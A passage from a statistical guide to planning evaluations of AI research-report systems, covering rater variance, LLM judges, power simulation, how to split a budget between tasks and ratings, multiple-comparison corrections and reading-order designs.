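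The formula gives nearly the same answer. In their high-variation setting, the difference between two systems has a standard deviation of 0.11 of the scale across raters and 0.14 across items. The residual standard deviation of a single rating is 0.26. Only the residual needs doubling, because the other two already describe differences:

$$\frac{0.11^2}{3} + \frac{0.14^2}{100} + \frac{2 \times 0.26^2}{300} = 0.0047$$

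The standard error is 0.068, so the smallest difference the evaluation can reliably detect is 0.19 of the scale (2.8 standard errors). Raters contribute 86% of the squared standard error, so adding a hundred items would reduce the standard error only slightly.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the raters' standard deviation of 0.11 is about 1 point. In the low-variation setting, their standard deviation is about 0.4 points. The worked example's 0.55 points is within the range that Card and colleagues found for these shorter texts.

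Their warning was also too mild, because the simulations counted a result as significant if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors, even with only three raters. With the cautious multiplier, the smallest detectable difference doubles to almost two fifths of the scale, or 3.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Few pairs of leading systems are likely to differ that much.

### Measuring the limit with LLM judges

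Human studies rarely have enough raters to measure the limit well. *LLM judges*, language models that score other models' answers, can rate far more, so several can judge every answer. Anand (2026) collected 350,000 such judgements in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. In the main experiment, nine judges scored answers from 42 systems, mostly 14 models with three different prompts each. They scored each answer three times from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public chatbot tests (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems' scores on them differed widely.

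With one judge and unlimited questions, the smallest difference Anand could separate from noise ranged from 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the set. Anand multiplies the standard error by 1.96 and does not account for power, so a study would miss a true difference of that size half the time. With 80% power, the smallest detectable difference ranges from about 0.57 to 1.56 points.

Anand also expresses the limit as a reliability between 0 and 1, the share of variation in the systems' average scores that comes from real differences between them. With one judge and unlimited questions it is

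$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sr}}$$

where $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance between systems. The choice of judges and the scoring method both changed this limit considerably.

| How judges scored | Highest reliability with one judge | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, general rubric, nine judges | 0.600 | 25 |
| MT-Bench, general rubric, six current judges | 0.798 | 5 |
| MT-Bench, its own instructions, eight judges | 0.798 | 3 |
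| Pairwise preferences, four judges | 0.986 | 1 |

The original nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one judge that ran through another provider. Removing these three raised the limit on all four sets of questions. On three of those sets, a single current judge could then exceed 0.8.

It also helped to use MT-Bench's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for some questions. On the same systems, questions and judges, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. These three changes were made at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most.

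### Pairwise judgements and close systems

Pairwise scoring gave the highest reliability. Judges chose the better of two answers, one from the system being tested and one from a fixed baseline model. Anand concludes that one judge is enough with this method, but that holds only for systems that are fairly far apart in quality. The systems in this experiment won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons.

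Two close systems would still be hard to tell apart with one judge, even with unlimited questions. The system-by-rater variance of win rates was 0.0011, so the smallest difference Anand's rule could separate from noise would be $1.96 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.0011}$, or about 9 percentage points. Anand's own figure for 805 questions is 9.8 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was only 7.0 points.

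The order of the answers also affected pairwise judgments. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so Anand ran every comparison in both orders.

Anand also applies these limits to published results. The median of 60 reported improvements on scales that could be converted to 0–5 was 0.28 points, and all 17 on MT-Bench were below that test's limit of 0.63 for 30 questions and one judge. This comparison is probably too harsh, because many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge's taste is likely to affect both versions similarly, which would cancel part of the system-by-rater variation.

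The limit also applies only to claims about judges in general. If the claim is only that one named judge prefers a model, that judge's taste doesn't count as error.

### What applies to human experts

The formula applies to both people and LLM judges. Its main assumption is that averaging several raters divides the system-by-rater variance by the number of raters, and one of Anand's checks supports this. Anand grouped judges into teams of two or three and measured how much the teams' average scores disagreed with each other. The observed variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times what the formula predicted, with a median of 1.01.

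The check doesn't guarantee that any particular panel is a good sample. Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after allowing for differences in how each judge used the scale. Three experts from one research group could similarly make system-by-rater variation look smaller than it is.

Anand's numbers don't apply to human experts, whose tastes may vary more. Anand also analysed SummEval, an older dataset in which three experts and five crowd workers rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles. The table gives the system-by-rater variance as a share of the variance between systems, and the highest reliability a single rater can reach given that share.

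| Rater | System-by-rater variance relative to variance between systems | Highest reliability with one rater |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.07–0.13 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Expert | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Crowd worker | 0.67 | 0.60 |

This suggests that evaluators need more human experts than LLM judges for the same reliability. But the evidence comes from ratings of one quality on one old summarisation task, and Anand thinks it probably makes the LLM judges look better than they are. It is also weak evidence about experts in general because it includes only three.

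Higher reliability doesn't make LLM judges much more accurate, either. On the same dataset, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability, or how repeatable the judges' own ranking of systems is, from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

It is less clear whether asking for preferences would reduce disagreement between raters as much. Some system-by-rater variation in scores comes from how raters use the scale. If one expert gives A a lead of 3 points and another gives it a lead of 1, they prefer the same system, but their scores add to the variance. Preferences remove that part of the variation but not real differences in taste. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study separated good answers from bad ones better with preferences than with rubrics, but the study doesn't show how much of the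 improvement came from less disagreement between raters. A pilot that collects both would show which format gives the smaller error for the evaluator's own experts.

### Simulating power from pilot data

The formulas assume a complete crossed design and roughly normal scores. If some ratings will be missing, or experts will choose between reports instead of scoring them, simulating the study is often easier. The evaluator simulates thousands of studies with a known true difference and counts how often the planned analysis detects that difference. Card and colleagues recommend this approach because it works for almost any design and requires the evaluator to state every assumption.

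For two systems and a crossed design, the steps are:

1. Choose the numbers of tasks and raters, the statistical test and the true lead $D$. The lead should be the smallest difference that matters, not the lead seen in the pilot.
2. For each rater, draw one random number from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the pilot's system-by-rater variance. This is the rater's lasting preference, and it stays the same on every task.
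3. For each task, draw one number in the same way with the system-by-task variance, and use it for every rater.
4. For each combination of task and rater, draw a residual. Add it to $D$, the rater's number and the task's number to get a simulated lead.
5. Run the planned test on the simulated leads and record whether it finds A significantly better.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times. The share of simulated studies that detect A's lead is the power.
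7. Set $D$ to zero and repeat. The test should now declare a difference, in either direction, in about 5% of studies.

In the worked example, the variances of the leads in steps 2 to 4 are 0.3, 2.0 and 4.0, double the values for single systems. If experts will give preferences, the evaluator can turn each simulated lead into a win for A, a tie or a win for B, choosing the cut-offs so that the share of ties matches that in the pilot. If experts will skip some reports, the evaluator can delete the leads for those reports before running the test.

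Step 7 is easy to leave out, but it would show that 1.96 is the wrong critical value for three raters. A test that produces too many false positives will also seem to have high power.

Drawing each rater's preference only once is equally important, because a simulation that draws new preferences for every task treats three experts as hundreds of people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares simulations that track each rater across items with simulations that don't. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, tracking raters raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one measure.

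Simulating more studies makes the power estimate more precise. Card and colleagues simulated 200 studies for each design, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points around a power of 80%. With 10,000 studies, the margin is less than 1 point. This margin covers only the randomness of the simulation. Errors in the variances estimated from the pilot usually matter far more, so the evaluator should repeat the procedure with pessimistic values, especially for system-by-rater variation.

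Another option is to draw random subsets of real ratings instead of simulating them. *Power contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2019) did this with eight large datasets from psychology and neuroscience. In one of them, a reaction-time experiment with 38 people, a study could reach 80% power with more than 20 people doing fewer than 10 trials each, or with 8 people doing more than 50 each. This method avoids assumptions about the shape of the data, but it needs a large dataset, because copying the ratings of three pilot experts to make a panel of ten doesn't show how seven new experts would rate the reports.

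A simulation can also define success differently. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) compares 24 systems, so it defines power as the chance of recovering their ranking. It set a minimum of 80 participants with 30 comparisons each, and recruited 106. For a choice between two products, the chance of detecting the smallest difference that matters is usually more relevant.

If the simulated power is too low and the budget can't grow, the evaluator can still run the study as long as they report the low power. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026), which uses ratings by practitioners, lists the power of each planned analysis. The power to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the competencies it tests was only about 45%, and the paper marks those comparisons "caution needed". This tells readers that if those comparisons show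 no significant difference, the study would probably have missed a difference of that size.

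## Dividing a fixed budget between more tasks and more ratings of each report

If each comparison takes an hour, 300 hours of expert time is enough for one expert to compare two systems on each of 300 tasks, or for three experts to do so on each of 100. Two research groups have given opposite advice on this choice, but their studies measure different things, and only one of the studies resembles a comparison of research reports.

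### The case for one rating per report

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used professional translators' ratings of 181 English documents, each translated into 15 German and 13 Chinese versions, including one human translation in each language. The translators marked each error and its severity, and a weighting scheme turned the marks into scores. For each document, three translators from a pool of seven rated all the German versions, and three from a pool of six rated all the Chinese versions. This produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments, usually one sentence each.

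Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then checked whether one study's conclusions held up in another. Their measure, *stable ranking probability*, is the share of pairs of studies run the same way in which every significant difference in one study points in the same direction in the other, even if it isn't significant there. For example, a pair fails this test if one study finds A significantly better than B and C significantly better than D, but the other puts D slightly ahead of C.

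Studies with one rating on each document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents, in both languages. This measure of stability could make a weak design look better than it is, because a study that finds no significant differences automatically counts as stable. But some of these systems differed greatly in quality, so most simulated studies should have found at least one significant difference. Riley and colleagues also reached the same recommendations using about a dozen other measures.

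The variance formula for A's lead explains the result. Suppose each system gets $N$ ratings in total, with $k$ ratings per report, so that there are $N/k$ tasks. If $R$ raters share the work equally, and each reads both systems' reports on a task, the variance is

$$\text{Var} = 2\left(\frac{k\,\sigma^2_{st}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sr}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{N}\right)$$

Only the system-by-task term contains $k$, and it grows with $k$. If adding tasks costs nothing and the rater pool stays the same, rating a report a second time is never better than rating a report on a new task. The variances in this formula affect only how much precision is lost by rating reports twice, whereas Riley and colleagues write that the choice itself depends on whether raters or documents add more noise. With the previous section's illustrative variances (1.0 for system-by-task, 0.15 for system-by-rater and 2.0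 for the residual) and ten raters, 300 tasks rated once give a standard error of 0.22, and 150 tasks rated twice give 0.24.

Single ratings can be useful even when they are unreliable, because most of the disagreement between raters can average out across documents. When two of the Chinese translators ranked the systems on a single document, their rankings had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.29. Over all the documents they had both rated, it was 0.85.

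### The case for many ratings per item

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) use simulations to argue for the opposite. They compare models that produce ratings, such as how toxic a comment is, and treat the model whose ratings are closer to people's as the better one.

The simulations start from seven datasets of tweets, online comments, product reviews and chatbot conversations, most of them labelled for offensiveness, hate speech or abuse. For each item, the program draws human ratings from a distribution fitted to the real data. Model A's answers come from the same distribution and model B's from a slightly shifted one, so a good study should find that A is better. Homan and colleagues then vary how they split a fixed budget of ratings between more items and more ratings per item.

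Collecting 100 ratings per item often gave the strongest results. For one set of social media comments, the design that reliably detected a moderate shift with the fewest ratings used 2,000, or 100 on each of 20 comments. That result came from scoring the models by their average distance from the average human rating. By the same measure, 100 ratings per item was also best for five of the other six datasets.

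Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". When they scored models by whether each model's most common answer matched the most common human answer, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of five datasets. When they scored how closely the models matched the full split of human opinion, the best number of ratings per item was between 40 and 240, and a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise this as using more items to measure the majority vote and more raters to measure the range of opinions.

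This advice is sound when the evaluator wants to know the range of opinion. If 55% of people call one comment toxic and 95% call another toxic, the majority vote is the same for both, and one rating of each can't show the difference. Similarly, to estimate within 10 percentage points what share of experts would reject a single research report, an evaluator needs about 96 experts to read it.

### Why the recommendations differ

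Many ratings help in these simulations largely because the simulations score models by the distance between their average answer and the average human rating. Suppose human ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1 point, and answers from models A and B vary by the same amount. A's answers have the same average as the human ratings, but B's average half a point higher. With one human rating and one answer from each model per comment, the average distance from the human rating is 1.13 points for A and 1.20 for B. Random scatter increases both distances and almost hides B's error. With 100 ratings and 100 answers from each model, the distances between the averages are 0.11 for A and 0.50 for B.

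The measured gap between the models therefore grows from 0.07 to 0.39 points. On a budget of 2,500 human ratings, this gap is about 3 standard errors when 2,500 comments are each rated once, and about 12 when 25 comments are each rated 100 times. This explanation fits the results of Pandita and colleagues. When they scored models on the full split of opinion, confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight ratings per item on the five datasets. Extra ratings helped by making the measured difference larger, not more precise.

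This effect doesn't arise when experts score research reports directly. If A's reports are half a point better on average, the expected lead is half a point whether one expert or a hundred read each report.

The simulations also leave out most of the variation that makes extra tasks valuable. Homan and colleagues make model B worse than model A on every item, by varying amounts, so a few items are enough to reveal the difference. Some of the best designs in *Forest vs Tree* cover only seven or eight items, and one, with 240 ratings per tweet and a budget of 250 ratings, covers a single tweet. Real systems win on some tasks and lose on others, so one question is not enough to choose between two research tools.

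Homan and colleagues conclude that more items are better than more ratings per item when models are compared by wins, the share of items on which one model comes closer to the human average. Of their measures, this is the closest to an expert preference between two reports. Their tables support the conclusion only weakly, since the best design for wins still used 100 ratings per item on six of the seven datasets at the moderate shift. With a shift twice as large, it used between 1 and 50. They suggest that their method could be adapted to ratings of generated text by dropping the answer key, but they didn't test this.

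Riley and colleagues' evidence is much more relevant to the usual question of which system writes better reports on average, because their raters judged the quality of system-written texts. However, their texts were shorter than research reports, and they never tested more than two ratings per document.

### Ratings per report and the size of the pool

Korn and Welty illustrate the choice with a restaurant example in which either 1,000 people each try one meal or 20 people all try the same 50 meals. Both plans produce 1,000 ratings, but they differ in the number of raters as well as the number of ratings per meal, and an evaluator can change either number without changing the other.

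Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found that researchers often don't report how many raters they used. Of the 95 evaluations of automatic summaries they surveyed, only 26 fully described who had rated what, and nearly all of those had a few people rate everything.

To measure how much this matters, Steen and Markert collected ratings for five summaries each of 100 news articles. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five and had a different group of three crowd workers rate each block, for 60 workers in total. They fitted a statistical model that let raters differ in which system they preferred, and used it to simulate studies with 100 articles, three ratings per summary, and between 3 and 75 raters. Statistical power dropped sharply when only a few people rated everything, although the number of ratings never changed.

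In the same data, there is evidence that a large pool of ratings can produce consistent results even when individual raters disagree. Raters scored the coherence of summaries on a 7-point scale, and their agreement on single summaries was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.22. But when Steen and Markert split the ratings into halves with no raters or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was this high partly because the systems differed widely, with averages from 3.5 to 5.3.

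Steen and Markert also compared one rating per summary with three, keeping the total number of ratings the same. Each person rated summaries of five articles in both designs, so the number of raters was the same and only the number of articles changed. One rating per summary always gave more statistical power, which agrees with Riley and colleagues' result for translations.

Some evidence for collecting more ratings per item reflects the effect of a larger pool of raters. In the chatbot simulations from *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracking individual raters raised the best number of ratings per item, but every rater read every conversation, so more ratings per item also meant more raters. On a dataset where different groups rated different batches of comments, tracking raters raised the budget needed for one measure from 500 ratings to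 2,500, but one rating per comment remained the best choice.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that their emoji study would have needed 27 raters instead of three to rank its eight systems reliably. Even 27 is probably too few, because the three raters' conflicting preferences alone could have produced differences as large as those between the systems' averages.

A study can use more raters without increasing the total amount of reading. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of medical answers several paragraphs long, split six annotators into two groups of three and gave each group the answers to 50 of 100 patient questions. Each person read half as much as if one group had rated everything, and the study drew on six people's preferences instead of three.

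### Four ways to spend 300 ratings

The table applies the same illustrative variances to four designs. In each design, each system gets 300 ratings, every expert who judges a task reads both systems' reports, and all experts judge the same number of tasks. The last column shows the smallest true lead that the design would detect with 80% power, using the cautious multiplier for the number of raters.

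| Design | Ratings per report | Rater pool | Variance from tasks | Variance from raters | Residual | Standard error | Detectable lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, the same 3 raters | 3 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.37 | 2.1 points |
| 30 tasks, the same 10 raters | 10 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 1.0 points |
| 100 tasks, 3 raters each from a pool of 10 | 3 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.8 points |
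| 300 tasks, 1 rater each from a pool of 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.22 | 0.7 points |

Dividing the work on 100 tasks among ten experts instead of three reduces the standard error from 0.37 to 0.25, with the same total amount of reading. The smallest detectable lead falls by more than half, partly because ten raters give a better estimate of how much experts disagree. With ten experts, tripling the number of tasks reduces the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.22.

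The design with 30 tasks and ten raters uses as many raters as the last two designs but wastes much of their work, because all ten read the same reports. An evaluator who has recruited ten experts should usually give them different tasks.

The design with 300 tasks is also the easiest to analyse. Each expert judges 30 tasks that nobody else judges, so the ten experts' average leads are independent, and an ordinary t-test on those ten averages is valid. Steen and Markert recommend planning for this kind of averaging, because an evaluator can't do it if raters choose freely what to read.

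### Including the cost of tasks

The table doesn't count the work of creating tasks. If a task takes 15 hours to write and check, as it did for Wang and colleagues, the 200 extra tasks in the last design would take 3,000 hours and reduce the standard error by only 0.03. Sometimes it is cheaper to get more information from each task by paying for more ratings.

Let $c_t$ be the cost of one task, including writing it, running both systems and preparing the reports. Let $c_r$ be the cost of one expert comparing the two reports. With $k$ experts per task, a budget $B$ pays for

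$$T = \frac{B}{c_t + k c_r}$$

tasks. The system-by-rater term depends only on the size of the pool, so it doesn't affect the choice of $k$. The rest of the variance is

$$\frac{2}{T}\left(\sigma^2_{st} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{k}\right) = \frac{2}{B}\left(\sigma^2_{st} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{k}\right)(c_t + k c_r)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\frac{2}{B}\left(\sigma^2_{st}c_t + \sigma^2_e c_r + k\,\sigma^2_{st}c_r + \frac{\sigma^2_e c_t}{k}\right)$$

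The term $k\,\sigma^2_{st}c_r$ rises with $k$ because each extra rating leaves less money for tasks. The term $\sigma^2_e c_t/k$ falls because extra ratings average out noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of ratings per task:

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r} \times \frac{\sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_{st}}}$$

In the example, the residual variance is twice the system-by-task variance. If a task takes 15 hours and a comparison takes one hour, the best number of ratings is $\sqrt{15 \times 2} \approx 5.5$, and five and six ratings are equally good. If a task takes only half an hour, perhaps because users have already asked the question and it needs only light editing, the best number is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 2} = 1$.

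The table shows what 720 hours would buy in each case, with a pool of ten experts.

| Ratings per report | Number of 15-hour tasks | Standard error | Number of half-hour tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.40 | 480 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.34 | 205 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.33 | 130 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 30 | 0.33 | 75 | 0.25 |

When tasks are expensive, one rating per report is too few, but anything from three to nine gives nearly the same precision. The evaluator doesn't need an exact estimate of the two variances, which a small pilot can't provide anyway. For 15-hour tasks, the best number of ratings per report is about 2 with the invented pilot's variances and about 10 with those from Card and colleagues' high-variation setting. Choosing five would increase the part of the variance that depends on this choice by only 7% in one case and 13% in the other.

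Medical researchers face a similar choice when they randomise whole schools or clinics. Copas and Hooper (2021) note in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* that if nearly all the variation is between groups, a trial needs many groups and their size hardly matters. If groups barely differ, a few large ones are as informative as many small ones. Tasks correspond to the groups and ratings to the people in them, so a large system-by-task variance favours more tasks with fewer ratings each.

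Uncertainty about the variances matters more for the total budget, which the evaluator can set using pessimistic estimates from the pilot. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* also plans for the largest plausible values.

Tasks from an earlier study cost almost nothing to reuse, so under the formula it is usually best to collect one rating per task. Once every suitable task has a rating, the evaluator can spend any remaining money on second ratings or on writing new tasks.

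### The cost of a larger pool

The calculation so far keeps the pool at ten experts. Each added expert also needs initial training, but this can take little time compared with the reading. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), each of three experts had a two-hour training session, and judging one pair of outputs then took 68 minutes on average, so training an expert took less time than judging two pairs.

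Suppose an evaluator with 720 hours and half-hour tasks doubles the pool of experts from 10 to 20, and each added expert takes up two extra hours. This leaves enough time for 466 tasks instead of 480, and the standard error falls from 0.21 to 0.17. With ten experts, the standard error would stay slightly above 0.17 even with an unlimited number of tasks.

Finding suitable experts usually takes longer than training them. In this example, doubling the pool of experts would still improve precision if each new expert used up to 39 hours of the budget. With 15-hour tasks and five ratings per report, the limit is nearly 12 hours, because tasks then contribute more of the error and losing some of them reduces precision more. Both limits depend on the system-by-rater variance and would be higher if experts disagreed more than this example assumes.

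### When to collect more than one rating

A study with only one rating per report can't show how closely experts agree. It also can't separate residual noise from system-by-task variation, so it is of little help in planning the next study. Having two experts rate a small share of the tasks solves both problems with little loss of precision. With 300 comparisons and ten experts, the evaluator could use 270 tasks, giving 240 to one expert each and 30 to two. The standard error would rise only from 0.224 to 0.227. Thirty pairs of verdicts give a rough estimate of agreement and may also reveal an expert who misunderstood the instructions.

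More ratings of each report also make sense when the conclusion covers only a fixed list of tasks, such as 40 reports that a company commissions every quarter. Differences between those tasks then don't count as error, and only more raters, more ratings or new runs of the systems can reduce the remaining error. With 40 tasks and a budget for 200 comparisons, the evaluator would collect five comparisons per task, ideally using far more than five raters in total.

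## Choosing how many systems to compare and who reads which reports

Most of the calculations so far compare two systems, but buyers often want to compare five or six. Each extra system adds reports to read and pairs to compare, and tends to narrow the gaps between adjacent systems in the ranking.

| Systems | Reports to read for 100 tasks | Hours at 16 minutes each | Pairs | Average gap between neighbours |
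|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 53 | 1 | 1.13 points |
| 3 | 300 | 80 | 3 | 0.85 points |
| 6 | 600 | 160 | 15 | 0.51 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 267 | 45 | 0.34 points |

With $S$ systems there are $S(S-1)/2$ pairs. The last column assumes that the systems' true qualities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. Going from two systems to six then cuts the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking by more than half, so separating them takes about five times as many tasks, and each task takes three times as much reading.

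Comparing many systems can leave their ranks very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 snapshot of the mathematics leaderboard on Arena, where users compare chatbots. The top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29. A system is worth including only if its result could change somebody's decision.

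### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose six systems are equally good and the evaluator tests all 15 pairs, each at the usual 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is about 37%. It would be 54% if the tests were independent, but pairs that share a system tend to produce false positives together.

The *Bonferroni method* divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so 15 tests at 0.33% each keep that chance at or below 5%. The threshold for each pair rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.94.

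For 80% power, the true difference must exceed the threshold by a further 0.842 standard errors. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, the tasks needed grow with the square of that total:

$$\frac{(2.94 + 0.842)^2}{(1.96 + 0.842)^2} = \frac{14.3}{7.85} = 1.82$$

Testing all 15 pairs therefore takes about 80% more tasks than testing one. Each test still has 80% power, so the chance of detecting every real difference is lower.

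| What the evaluator tests | Comparisons | Threshold | Extra tasks | Tasks to detect a 60% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair named in advance | 1 | 1.96 | None | 194 |
| Three pairs named in advance | 3 | 2.39 | 33% | 259 |
| Five systems, each against one baseline | 5 | 2.58 | 49% | 290 |
| All pairs of six systems | 15 | 2.94 | 82% | 354 |
| All pairs of ten systems | 45 | 3.26 | 114% | 418 |

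Comparing only a few pairs of systems saves many tasks, but the evaluator has to write down which pairs before seeing any ratings. Someone who picks the three most interesting pairs after seeing the results has in effect tested all 15.

Comparing every system with one baseline suits a buyer who wants to know whether anything beats the tool they already use, but it doesn't show which of two systems that beat the baseline is better. It also requires more reading if experts see the reports in separate pairs. With five systems and a baseline, they read ten reports per task, five of them the baseline's, instead of six.

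The Bonferroni method is slightly too strict because it doesn't account for the overlap between pairs. Sargent and colleagues instead calculate the threshold from how all the estimated differences vary together. For six systems measured equally well and independently, their method would lower the threshold from 2.94 to 2.85 and save only about 4% of the tasks.

The correction widens intervals far more when the panel is small. If raters are the main source of error, it raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.26 to 3.95 with ten raters, and from 4.30 to 17.3 with three. Three raters are too few to compare all 15 pairs and generalize the results to experts as a whole.

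### Giving one expert every report on a task

Who reads what can matter as much as how many reports experts read. A sound assignment for several systems goes like this:

1. Remove the systems' names from the reports and give each report a random code.
2. Divide the tasks among the experts at random, within each specialty if necessary, so that everyone gets the same number.
3. Give the expert every system's report on each of their tasks, or a balanced subset if that is too much reading.
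4. Vary the reading order from task to task and expert to expert.
5. Give some tasks to more than one expert, so that the evaluator can compare how harsh they are.

The best evidence for the third step comes from Riley and colleagues, who used translation ratings to simulate three ways of assigning work to raters. Having one rater score every system's translation of a document made results far more stable than assigning translations without restrictions, and roughly doubled stability for German. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less.

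They explain that unrestricted assignment may send most of one system's work to a lenient rater. Giving each rater the same number of texts from each system prevents that, but a rater who is strict about style in one subject might still read only one system's text on it. When the same rater reads every system's version of a text, that strictness affects all the systems alike.

In the invented pilot, the variance of A's lead over B on one task, as judged by one expert, was 2.89 (the sum of its three components). Rater leniency had a variance of about 1.65. If one expert scored A's report and another scored B's, both experts' leniency would affect the lead, adding about 3.3 to its variance and more than doubling it.

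*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of translation, had each rater score all ten systems' versions of every document they were assigned. Three raters from a pool of six scored each document, and the study rotated documents through all 20 possible groups of three.

### Equal workloads

Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, which gave more stable results in their German dataset, although very unequal workloads did better in their Chinese one. The Chinese raters agreed well about the systems overall but poorly about single documents. The Chinese documents were split into two halves, each with its own three raters. When one rater read nearly all of a half, the noise from single documents averaged out, and the final ranking was much the same whichever raters did the reading. When several raters shared the work, the ranking depended more on who had read which document.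 Riley and colleagues see this as a reason to reduce such noise through clear guidelines and training.

The Chinese result may also be partly due to how the simulation worked. In its most unequal form, one of three raters read each half of the documents, so only nine different studies were possible for a given set of documents. About one in nine pairs of studies would therefore have used exactly the same ratings and agreed automatically.

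For a claim about experts in general, unequal workloads can only hurt. If rater $r$ does a share $p_r$ of the work, the panel averages out lasting preferences only as well as this number of equally busy raters:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_r p_r^2}$$

If one of ten experts does half the work and the other nine split the rest equally, the sum of the squared shares is 0.25 + 9 × 0.056² = 0.278, and the panel is equivalent to 3.6 raters with equal workloads. This can easily happen when experts sign up for as many tasks as they like, so the evaluator should limit how many each expert can take.

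### Order and blinding

Experts may read the first report more carefully than the last, or mark a decent report down because it follows an excellent one. Random order stops either effect from favouring one system on average. A *Williams design* goes further by making each item appear equally often in each position and equally often directly after every other item. *edibble* (2023), a paper on software for planning experiments, describes a study that used such designs to give 29 raters different orders for the same ten essays. A Williams design for six systems needs only six orders: ABFCED, BCADFE, CDBEAF, DECFBA, EFDACB and FAEBDC.

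Removing a system's name from a report is rarely enough to hide which system wrote it. The evaluator should also check whether the report names its own product, links to the vendor's site or uses a distinctive citation style. Converting all reports to one layout removes more clues, but it can also disadvantage a system, as it may have done to Elicit in the study by Hwang and colleagues.

Asking experts to guess each report's source after they finish rating shows how well the blinding worked. *IdeaTaste* (2026), in which reviewers judged research ideas, used equal numbers of AI proposals and human papers so that nobody could score well by always guessing the more common source. With six systems, random guesses would be right about 10 times in 60, so if experts are right 16 or more times, they are probably recognising something.

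### Six systems, three reports at a time

Six reports on one task take more than an hour and a half to read. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested how many versions of a text professional translators can judge side by side. With three on the screen instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the typical difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. With four, raters took slightly longer than with three and disagreed more.

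The evidence for comparing exactly three systems is modest, since raters were most consistent with themselves when they saw four. The passages were also at most 120 words long. Much of the time saved probably came from reading the source text only once, and research reports have no shared source text, so the saving would be smaller.

Zouhar and colleagues also found that a translation's score fell by about half a point on average when a stronger one appeared on the same screen. They describe this effect as smaller than the differences between systems, but their two best systems were only 0.6 points apart when raters saw three translations at a time. Grouping translations at random or in a balanced way matters most when systems are that close.

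The simplest solution is to split the six reports into two sittings of three, with the same expert reading both sets. If that is still too much, each expert can read three reports per task in a *balanced incomplete* plan. For systems A to F, ten tasks cover every pair exactly twice:

ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE, CDF

Each system appears in five of the ten tasks. Each expert should complete whole sets of ten tasks, so that everyone reads equally many reports from every system.

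The systems' raw averages are no longer comparable, because A and B were mostly read on different tasks. The evaluator first subtracts the average of the three scores on a task from each of those scores. This removes the task's difficulty and the rater's leniency, but it also removes part of the real differences. Suppose A is $a$ points better than the average of all six systems, so the other five are worse by a total of $a$. A makes up a third of every average subtracted from its scores. Each rival appears in two of A's five tasks and also makes up a third of the average there, which gives it a weight of 2/15. A's adjusted average is therefore

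$$a - \left(\frac{a}{3} - \frac{2a}{15}\right) = 0.8a$$

and dividing by 0.8 restores the full difference. This calculation uses indirect evidence as well as direct comparisons. If A beats C on one task and C beats B on another, that counts in A's favour against B.

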